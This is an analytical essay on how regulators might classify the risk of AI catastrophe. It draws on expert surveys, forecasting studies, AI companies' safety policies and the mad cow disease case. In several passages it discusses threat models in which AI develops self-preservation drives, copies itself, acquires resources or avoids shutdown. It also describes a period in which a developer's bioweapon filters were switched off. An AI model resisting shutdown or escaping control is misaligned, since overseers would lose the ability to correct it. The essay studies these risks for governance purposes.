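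The answers depend heavily on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, before hearing the speakers, gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a version of the same question. People who attend an event on existential risk are probably more worried than most, but the wording also differed slightly and AI had improved since the earlier survey.

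The wording of a survey question can also make the danger seem less prominent. When researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", few named an existential threat, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This is compatible with a median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction, because someone who gives that estimate may worry more about disinformation, which she can already see.

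Experts' priorities also vary widely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts could each choose, from a list of 24 kinds of AI risk, the three that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks got the most support, at 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5%. But a priority combines how likely someone thinks a harm is with how much they mind it, so these figures can't separate disagreement about facts from disagreement about values.

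### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about the beliefs behind the estimates. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only 9% were AI safety researchers, so the results for that group come from about ten people. Field reached most of them through a fellowship programme he belonged to.

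Respondents rated nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks were overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Overall, 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and 51% expected these drives to emerge.

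Most of these beliefs are predictions about how AI will behave, which suggests that the dispute is factual. The survey also included a moral question, whether some AIs might have welfare that people should care about. Field found that 57% agreed and that the answers correlated little with the other beliefs. 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who thought other people overstated those risks.

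Values may still play a part. Field asked when, if ever, people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. On a five-point scale, respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AI off 3.4 on average, while those who wanted it never built rated it 1.8. A single survey can't show whether people oppose AGI because they think nobody could turn it off, or doubt it could be turned off because they already oppose it.

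Field suspects that some sceptics don't know the research. When he asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as staying switched on, 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. If ignorance explained the dispute, the risk might be complex after all, and the remedy would be for the experts to read each other's work.

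The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. It could also arise because worried people have more reason to read about AI safety. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts, ranging from a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell to a news article that did not mention existential risk. Their opinions hardly changed, and he could not show that any text had an effect, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test.

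### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much longer test in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The researchers brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events such as elections and wars. The concerned participants were experts in the field, whom the researchers found through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and through the wider effective altruism movement.

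The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31. The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse of the population or economy lasting at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100: at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
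| The same question at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically important kinds of thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The groups barely converged, and the discussion does not explain all of the change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI after GPT-4's release.

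Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century. They disagreed about four questions of fact: how soon it would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

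The participants then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair, one from each group, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%, on average across the possible answers.

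The study gives an example of how little such an answer may change. A sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and thinks a certain warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing. If it appears, she raises her estimate to 3.4%, and if it doesn't, she lowers it to 0.4%. She takes the evidence seriously, but even if the sign appears, her estimate is still far below the concerned group's.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. Concerned participants would learn most from progress in research on controlling AI, and sceptics from lethal new technologies or real demonstrations of AI seeking power. The July 2026 break-in happened too late to be included in the study, but some sceptics might count it as such a demonstration.

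The researchers chose participants for their strong disagreement, so the gap between the groups does not show how far apart experts usually are. The groups also differed in profession, which makes it hard to tell whether the concerned participants were worried because they knew more about AI or because they belonged to a community that worries about it more.

### What the two groups would tolerate

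Some sceptics in the study found their own low estimates alarming. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying deserved the same policy response as a 25% chance. These participants seem to have disagreed with the concerned group much more about how likely a catastrophe was than about how bad it would be.

That difference matters when a missed danger is between 4 and about 830 times as bad as a needless restriction. In that range, the formula for choosing a legal default favours restricting AI at a probability of 20% but not at 0.12%.

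If a legislator thinks the catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as the restriction, she needs to know which group is right. If she thinks it would be 10,000 times as bad, she favours restriction on either group's estimate, and her dispute with an opponent who thinks it would be only twice as bad is about values.

A survey can separate facts from values by asking the same people about both. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, compared national security experts' estimates of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe with the probability they would tolerate in exchange for continued US leadership in AI. For 61% of them, the estimate was at or above the level they would tolerate. Two respondents could agree on the probability of catastrophe and still give opposite advice because they valued American leadership differently.

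### Different starting points

The sceptics in the 2023 study tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, so something as sudden as extinction would be surprising. The concerned participants started from an earlier arrival of a more intelligent species, the spread of humans, which was often followed by the extinction of large mammals. Both groups knew about slow economic change and the extinction of the mammoths, but they disagreed about which of the two AI would resemble.

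The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future.

Suppose a sceptic and a concerned expert start from the study's final estimates of 0.12% and 20%. They then see a finding that both consider ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the sceptic's estimate should rise to about 1.2% and the concerned expert's to about 71%. The gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to about 70, even though they interpret the same evidence in the same way.

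Three more independent findings of the same strength would raise the sceptic's estimate to 92% and the concerned expert's to almost 100%. So a dispute between people with different starting points can still be settled, but it can take far more evidence than either side expects to see soon. If the sceptic also thinks the findings mean little, because they support only one step in a long theoretical argument, the evidence may never lead the two to agree.

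The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks the decisive evidence may also come too late, as the title of his essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), suggests. He puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute found another difference in assumptions when it surveyed its newer panel about catastrophic risks in mid-2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's monthly surveys, which track the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, technologists, about 60 superforecasters and the general public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that panellists who attributed a large share of the total risk to AI found it hard to imagine a catastrophe in which AI played no part. Those who attributed a smaller share thought that other dangers would remain serious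 without AI. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a catastrophe caused by AI, which more data on AI models would not settle.

The median expert and the median superforecaster agreed on a more immediate question, both giving a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. In June, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament had also often agreed about the near future of AI while disagreeing about extinction.

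### Whether a forecasting record can settle it

An official might try to choose between the starting points by asking who has predicted AI progress best so far. Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

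Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He expected faster progress than most, but AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October, he writes, it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

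This record gives the official some reason to listen less to the sceptics of 2023. Most of them were superforecasters, whose opinions were valued because they had forecast other subjects well, but they have not forecast AI as well. The official can also check test scores and company revenues without deciding whether AI will kill anyone, so using them respects the independence principle. The record also counts against one of the sceptics' starting assumptions, that the technology would change slowly. One of the more accurate forecasts was *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress in which one of the two endings is human extinction. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described.

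The case against relying on track records is stronger, because predicting that AI will improve quickly is different from predicting that it will escape control. In 2023, both groups put the chance of very capable AI by 2100 at about 90%, but their estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of more than 100. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record on AGI. There are also no past cases of AI-caused extinction to test their forecasts against.

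The optimists have also been right about some things. Todd thinks that he and most other forecasters correctly predicted no large effects on economic output or employment by now. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI's abilities can grow quickly while its use spreads slowly.

Many of the misses may also have the same cause. Todd says forecasters could not tell in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would continue. When it did, people who had expected it to scored well on mathematics, programming and revenue together. Their success is closer to one lucky or skilful judgement than to several independent ones, and 18 months is a short time to tell luck from skill.

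Alexander says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that forecasting methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail for AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Alexander adds that some experts see nothing unusual to explain. But if skill at forecasting elections doesn't carry over to forecasting AI's abilities, an official has little reason to assume that skill at forecasting those abilities carries over to forecasting extinction.

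Alexander reports that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the question from the 2023 survey. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. But the models learned from much of the same text, including human arguments about AI risk, so their estimates are not independent of each other or of the human debate.

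A modest change in how much an official trusts each group would not affect the governance class much. If she gave equal weight to the two final estimates of 2023, she would put the chance of catastrophe at about 10%. If Todd's results led her to trust the concerned group three times as much as the sceptics, she would put it at about 15%, but she still would not have a reliable probability.

A better test would follow the same experts over time and check whether those who are right about many questions on AI also tend to fear a catastrophe. One such question could be whether AI will solve a Millennium problem by 2040. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave this at least an 81% chance, while another quarter gave it no more than 30%. The result would still support only one camp's general judgement about AI, and only indirectly its estimate of the risk of extinction.

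### Which class fits best

The studies provide moderate support for classing the risk of a catastrophic loss of control as "uncertain" rather than as any of the other classes. The camps' estimates differ enormously, mostly because their factual predictions differ, and nobody has a reliable way to choose between them. "Complex" fits less well because that class is for risks where experts can reach a usable estimate by debating causes. Participants in the 2023 study debated in much this way for eight weeks, and the gap between the camps barely narrowed. A future discovery about how AI models form goals could still move the risk into the "complex" class.

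The case against classing the risk as ambiguous is weaker. Field's results and the sceptics' comments suggest that values are not the main source of disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is, but the IST survey shows why values matter once someone has to choose a policy. An official could also treat the sceptics' and the concerned group's starting points as two legitimate readings of the same history. That would make the risk ambiguous under Renn and Klinke's 2013 definition, and under their order of precedence it would then go to public discussion.

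Neither procedure is designed for people who start from different expectations. Stakeholders negotiating a margin of safety for an uncertain risk need at least a rough idea of the danger, and here one group's estimate is more than 100 times the other's. A citizen panel can discuss what people should have to tolerate, but its members would also have to decide whether AI is more like electricity or more like what the arrival of humans was for mammoths.

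The samples limit how far these findings apply. Field's survey had a response rate of about 10%, and people who already cared about AI safety may have been more likely to answer. The 2023 study deliberately left out people with middling estimates of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 5% may be easier to persuade with new evidence than the study's participants, so the dispute among ordinary AI researchers could be more factual, and easier to settle, than the dispute between the study's two groups.

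## Acting on a provisional class

Eight weeks of argument barely changed the experts' views in the 2023 study, and an agency may have to regulate before anyone finds evidence that would change them. The agency can still assign a provisional class and state what would lead it to revise that class. IRGC's 2005 scheme has a similar fallback for when a screening board can't reach consensus. Officials then analyse the worst case, monitor the hazard and use only measures they can reverse.

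The fallback spares the board from deciding who is right, but somebody still has to decide what the worst case is. *Risk and uncertainty*, an essay on decisions without reliable probabilities, quotes the philosopher Dominic Roser's objection that almost any climate policy could conceivably end in human extinction, so people who plan for the worst have to limit themselves to "realistic" outcomes. But calling an outcome realistic means giving it at least some minimum probability, and the two AI camps disagree about which outcomes are that probable. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative and might leave extinction off the list of realistic outcomes, while Yudkowsky and Soares would put it at the top.

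### Choosing among three sets of rules

Suppose a hazard is either benign or dangerous, and an agency can choose routine rules, precaution or prevention. Precaution here means limits on exposure that the agency can later lift, and prevention means a ban. The losses in the table are invented and include the harm people suffer and the benefits they give up.

| Rules | Loss if benign | Loss if dangerous | Largest regret |
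|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| Precaution | 10 | 30 | 25 |
| Prevention | 40 | 5 | 40 |

If *p* is the probability that the hazard is dangerous, the expected losses are:

- routine rules: 100*p*
- precaution: 10 + 20*p*
- prevention: 40 − 35*p*

Precaution has the lowest expected loss for any probability between 12.5% and about 54.5%. Someone who puts the danger at 15% expects to lose 13 with precaution and 15 with routine rules. Someone who puts it at 50% expects to lose 20 with precaution and 22.5 with prevention (a ban). They can agree on precaution even though one thinks the danger is more than three times as likely. People who put it at 2% and 90% can't agree, because the first wants routine rules and the second wants a ban.

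Regret is the extra loss compared with the best choice in hindsight. If the hazard is dangerous, routine rules lead to a loss of 100 when prevention would have led to a loss of 5, so their regret is 95. Precaution has the smallest maximum regret, 25, and calculating this doesn't require a probability. An agency could therefore offer precaution as a compromise between people who put the chance of danger at 2% and at 90%. The person at 2% may reply that minimizing maximum regret ignores everything she knows about how unlikely the danger is.

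As with legal presumptions, more people accept caution when the stakes are higher. If the loss in the dangerous case were 10,000 under routine rules and still 30 under precaution, even the median sceptic of 2023 would just about accept precaution.

### What would change the class

The people at 15% and 50% may favour different classes after the next finding. Suppose both consider a test result three times as likely if the hazard is dangerous as if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, the higher estimate rises from 50% to 75%, which favours prevention, while the lower one rises from 15% to about 35%, which still favours precaution. If a reassuring result is instead half as likely when the hazard is dangerous, the lower estimate falls to about 8%, which favours routine rules, while the higher one falls to 33%, which still favours precaution.

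A condition such as "we will reconsider if the danger becomes more likely" would therefore restart the argument. The agency needs to name findings that anyone can check and say in advance which class follows from each. Both people have to compromise to agree on that list. The person at 15% might accept a ban if a certain test fails in return for routine rules if it passes, even though she would still consider the ban excessive.

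The two sides in the dispute have a reason to bargain before the result arrives, when neither knows which side it will favour. But each has a view about which result is more likely, so the bargain won't look equally good to both.

### When the losses are disputed

A pessimist might argue that limits on exposure would only delay the harm from a dangerous hazard, so the loss under precaution would be 95 instead of 30. If so, precaution is never the best choice, because routine rules have the lowest expected loss when the probability of danger is below about 30%, and prevention has the lowest above that. Prevention is now the choice under minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, because the largest regret from precaution has risen to 90.

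The pessimist, using minimax regret, switches to prevention at a less extreme figure, once the loss from failed precaution exceeds 45. If that loss exceeds about 76, precaution is not the best choice at any probability.

An optimist can similarly argue that precaution would keep useful products off the market for years, causing a loss of 35 if the hazard is benign. Precaution would then again never have the lowest expected loss. So the two camps can accept the same table and arithmetic and still disagree about the class, because they dispute how well precaution works and how much loss it causes. Yudkowsky and Soares think testing can't make superintelligence safe, which is close to claiming that the loss is 95.

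The table also treats the probability of danger as fixed, whatever the agency does. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues instead in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk from AI depends on how developers build and test their models, and on how societies govern them. If he is right, a class can change the probability of danger as well as the losses. That favours stricter classes if they make developers more careful, but the camps would still disagree about how far care can reduce the risk.

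### How AI companies have classified their own models

AI companies already act on provisional classes, although they don't use the IRGC's classes. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a stricter set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), but said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required the stricter level unless the company had established that a model was sufficiently far below the danger threshold.

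The safeguards included software that blocks a narrow range of dangerous answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also adopted more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which would slow a thief trying to copy the model's very large file. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold.

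OpenAI did something similar two months later with ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first product the company had classed as having "High" capability for biological risk, a class for models that could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model met this definition. The company gave gpt-5-thinking, released the following month, the same class for the same reason.

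In the scheme's terms, both companies treated biological misuse as an uncertain risk. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, recommends OpenAI's approach as a model for other developers.

The precautions were fairly cheap, which probably made them easier to adopt. Anthropic (2026) says it could implement ASL-3 on its own and at reasonable cost, but that the safeguards it had planned for more capable models might be impossible without help from other companies and governments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

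Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the July version was still in force in early December. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For future models, it no longer lists fixed controls and instead describes the safety arguments a developer should be able to make. It separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. It says it can't commit to following those recommendations alone, because if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

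Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. It may also pause when its policy doesn't require it to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

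### When the developer is the classifier

A developer knows more about its model than anyone else and can act before a law requires it to. But restrictions reduce its sales, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a disaster. Suppose a developer facing the losses in the first table bears all the loss if the hazard is benign but only a tenth if it is dangerous. If it considers only its own losses, it will prefer routine rules to precaution until the probability of danger reaches about 59%, instead of 12.5%.

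Anthropic and OpenAI both chose caution without proof of danger, so this calculation can't fully explain their decisions. Their managers may care about the victims, fear lawsuits or want a reputation for safety. Customers can also infer from a "High" label that a model is powerful. But these motives might not be enough if a company would lose its lead over competitors by adopting a stricter class.

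Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must also approve if the company's case depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway. The policy requires outside review only if both a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the published assessment leaves out important information. The trust can also request a review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section for Claude, the company's own model, to review the misalignment assessment.

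The company also defines the threshold. The model crosses it if AI could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July, when it clarified that the threshold is not met if AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Its reason is that progress might then continue at the same rate instead of accelerating. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define. Even so, an outsider would find it difficult to tell whether a revision was an honest clarification or was made for the company's convenience.

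Outside reviewers can make such judgements more visible. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to private data and an unredacted report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

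Five days after that review, Anthropic stated in a financial filing that it had met the threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying it relied on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said that its newest model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerned the direction of the company's research rather than a single model. An agency could use the same method to assign a class before the evidence is complete, when waiting would leave too little time to prepare.

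A class also gives no protection if its safeguards are switched off. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that for eleven months after ASL-3 began, the blocking software did not run on traffic from people hired by outside vendors to give feedback on the models. Roughly 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody reviewed the exchanges at the time.

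Anthropic later searched the transcripts with another of its models, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from people testing the model. To its credit, the company disclosed the gap itself, but officials who relied on the label would have overestimated the protection for almost a year.

### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

People sometimes agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called these cases "incompletely theorized agreements" in a 1995 article of that name. People who want to protect an endangered species because it may be useful to humans can vote for the same law as people who think the species has value of its own. Judges often agree about who should win a case while holding very different theories of the constitution. Sunstein thought such agreements made losing easier to bear, since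 the losers give up one decision without giving up their whole view.

Acting on a provisional class seems well suited to AI, where the camps start from different pictures of the world. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in late 2025 by writers from two of these camps, says that nobody has solved misalignment and that AI should not control critical systems. It supports transparency, auditing and reporting by AI companies. It also calls for governments to build the capacity to follow the companies' work and to watch for a secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself.

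Narayanan and Kapoor can support audits because they expect audits to reveal ordinary failures, such as poor security. *AI 2027* can support them because an audit might catch a company whose AI had begun to improve itself. An agency could require the audits without assigning the risk a class or asking either side to accept the other's reasons.

But the statement leaves out much of what a class should decide. If an audit is inconclusive, somebody has to bear the burden of proof, and the two groups would probably assign it to different people. They agreed on ways to collect evidence, which are much less restrictive than a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares did not sign, and the measures would satisfy them only as a supplement to a halt. They could object that measures for detecting danger would not prevent an imminent disaster.

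The agreement could also break down once the auditors start reporting findings, because the groups will then have to interpret them, as they did with the Hugging Face break-in. Still, they would be arguing with better evidence, and some of the people involved would have practice working together.

### Provisional classes that become permanent

A provisional class can last because nobody finds the evidence that would remove it, as Anthropic's account of its biological safeguards illustrates. The company's models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the danger is low. But passing doesn't show that the danger is high, because making a weapon takes more than knowledge. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

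Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity", although IRGC would call it uncertainty. Anthropic's safeguards were provisional in May 2025, and by July 2026 the company was promising to maintain or improve them without having settled the original question. That promise may well be right, since its models had become much more capable in the meantime. But the condition for lifting the safeguards had been a finding about one model, and a company that releases new models every few months may never finish studying any of them.

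The doubts also weakened the case for wider action. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to introduce similar safeguards. It now says that its own uncertainty is a weak argument to outsiders. Even if uncertainty is reason enough for a company to take precautions itself, its competitors can cite it as a reason to do nothing.

A provisional class can also last because people adapt to it. Inspectors learn its procedures, companies design products around it, and a firm that has paid for compliance may not want a new competitor to avoid the expense. A lenient class can last too, because investors and customers come to depend on a product that regulators have left alone.

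An expiry date would force officials to review the class. It would lapse after, say, two years unless they renewed it with written reasons. But the legislature would have to choose a legal presumption for what happens if the evidence is still inconclusive on that date. Two years may also be too long for a hazard that changes as quickly as AI, for which Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months.

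### Harm that comes before the review

A provisional class is easiest to defend when people can repair a mistake. Suppose the losses in the first table build up evenly over ten years, and a study will show after one year whether the hazard is benign or dangerous. The agency puts the probability of danger at 10%. After the study, it will choose routine rules if the hazard is benign and prevention if it is dangerous. The table gives the expected loss for each option for the first year.

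| First-year rules | All harm builds up evenly | Harm under routine rules comes at once | Harm under precaution comes at once too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1.45 | 10 | 10 |
| Precaution | 1.65 | 1.65 | 10.4 |
| Prevention | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

If the harm builds up evenly, the agency does slightly better with routine rules, since it can tighten them before most of the harm has happened. If all the harm under routine rules comes in the first year, precaution is about six times better. The last column uses the pessimist's loss of 95 and also assumes it comes in the first year. In that case only a ban keeps the expected loss low, even though the agency thinks the hazard is probably benign.

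Officials therefore have to ask whether anyone can undo the harm as well as the rule. A government can repeal a rule that lets companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, but the companies can't recall copies people have already downloaded. A ban can also do permanent damage. If it delays a medicine by three years, lifting it won't help the patients who died in that time.

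### Mad cow disease

British officials faced most of these problems with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle that vets identified in 1986. In February 1989 a working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood reported that the risk to people appeared remote. It relied heavily on a comparison with scrapie, a similar disease that sheep had carried for over two centuries without apparent harm to humans. The working party added that if this assessment was wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious".

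BSE plausibly belongs in the uncertain class because the estimated risk was low, the evidence was thin and the worst case was terrible. Some of the government's measures fitted that class well. It banned cattle feed made from the remains of ruminants in 1988, and in November 1989 it banned brain, spinal cord and other high-risk offal from human food. The government could have lifted either ban later if the disease had proved harmless to people.

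Officials' public statements would have suited a simple risk. According to IRGC's *Risk Governance Deficits* (2009), officials repeatedly said that British beef was safe and played down the importance of their own precautions. In May 1990 vets reported a disease similar to BSE in a domestic cat. Cats were not known to catch scrapie, so this was evidence against the comparison with scrapie that the reassuring estimate relied on. That month the agriculture minister, John Gummer, responded to public alarm by offering his young daughter a beefburger on camera.

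Lord Phillips, who led the later public inquiry, found that people kept citing the Southwood report as if it were scientifically certain, when it gave only a provisional opinion. The working party had warned that it might be wrong, but nobody had committed the government to a particular response if certain evidence appeared, so the government responded to each new finding with more reassurance.

The precautions were also weaker in practice than on paper. IRGC says that, out of concern for the industry, officials delayed the feed ban by five weeks and enforced the offal ban very laxly. In 1995 inspectors were still finding pieces of spinal cord attached to carcasses. Slaughterhouse workers who had heard for years that beef was safe had little reason to think that a scrap of spinal cord mattered. If precaution is badly enforced, its loss in the dangerous case rises from the 30 in the first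 table towards the pessimist's 95.

On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the most likely explanation for ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in humans. IRGC puts the cost to the government at £4.4 billion by 2001 and the number of deaths at 165 by September 2009.

The provisional measures still did some good. Cases in cattle peaked at more than 36,000 in 1992 and then fell as the feed ban took effect, and the offal ban kept at least some infected tissue out of food. The government took both steps before experts agreed that people were in danger.

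It could also have stated in 1989 that infection in a species that doesn't catch scrapie would lead to stricter inspections and a plain public warning. The cat would have met that condition almost six years before the announcement. This is easier to see in hindsight, and the experts of 1989 might have picked a different warning sign. Such a commitment also wouldn't have saved everyone, since many of the victims had probably eaten infected meat before the offal ban began.
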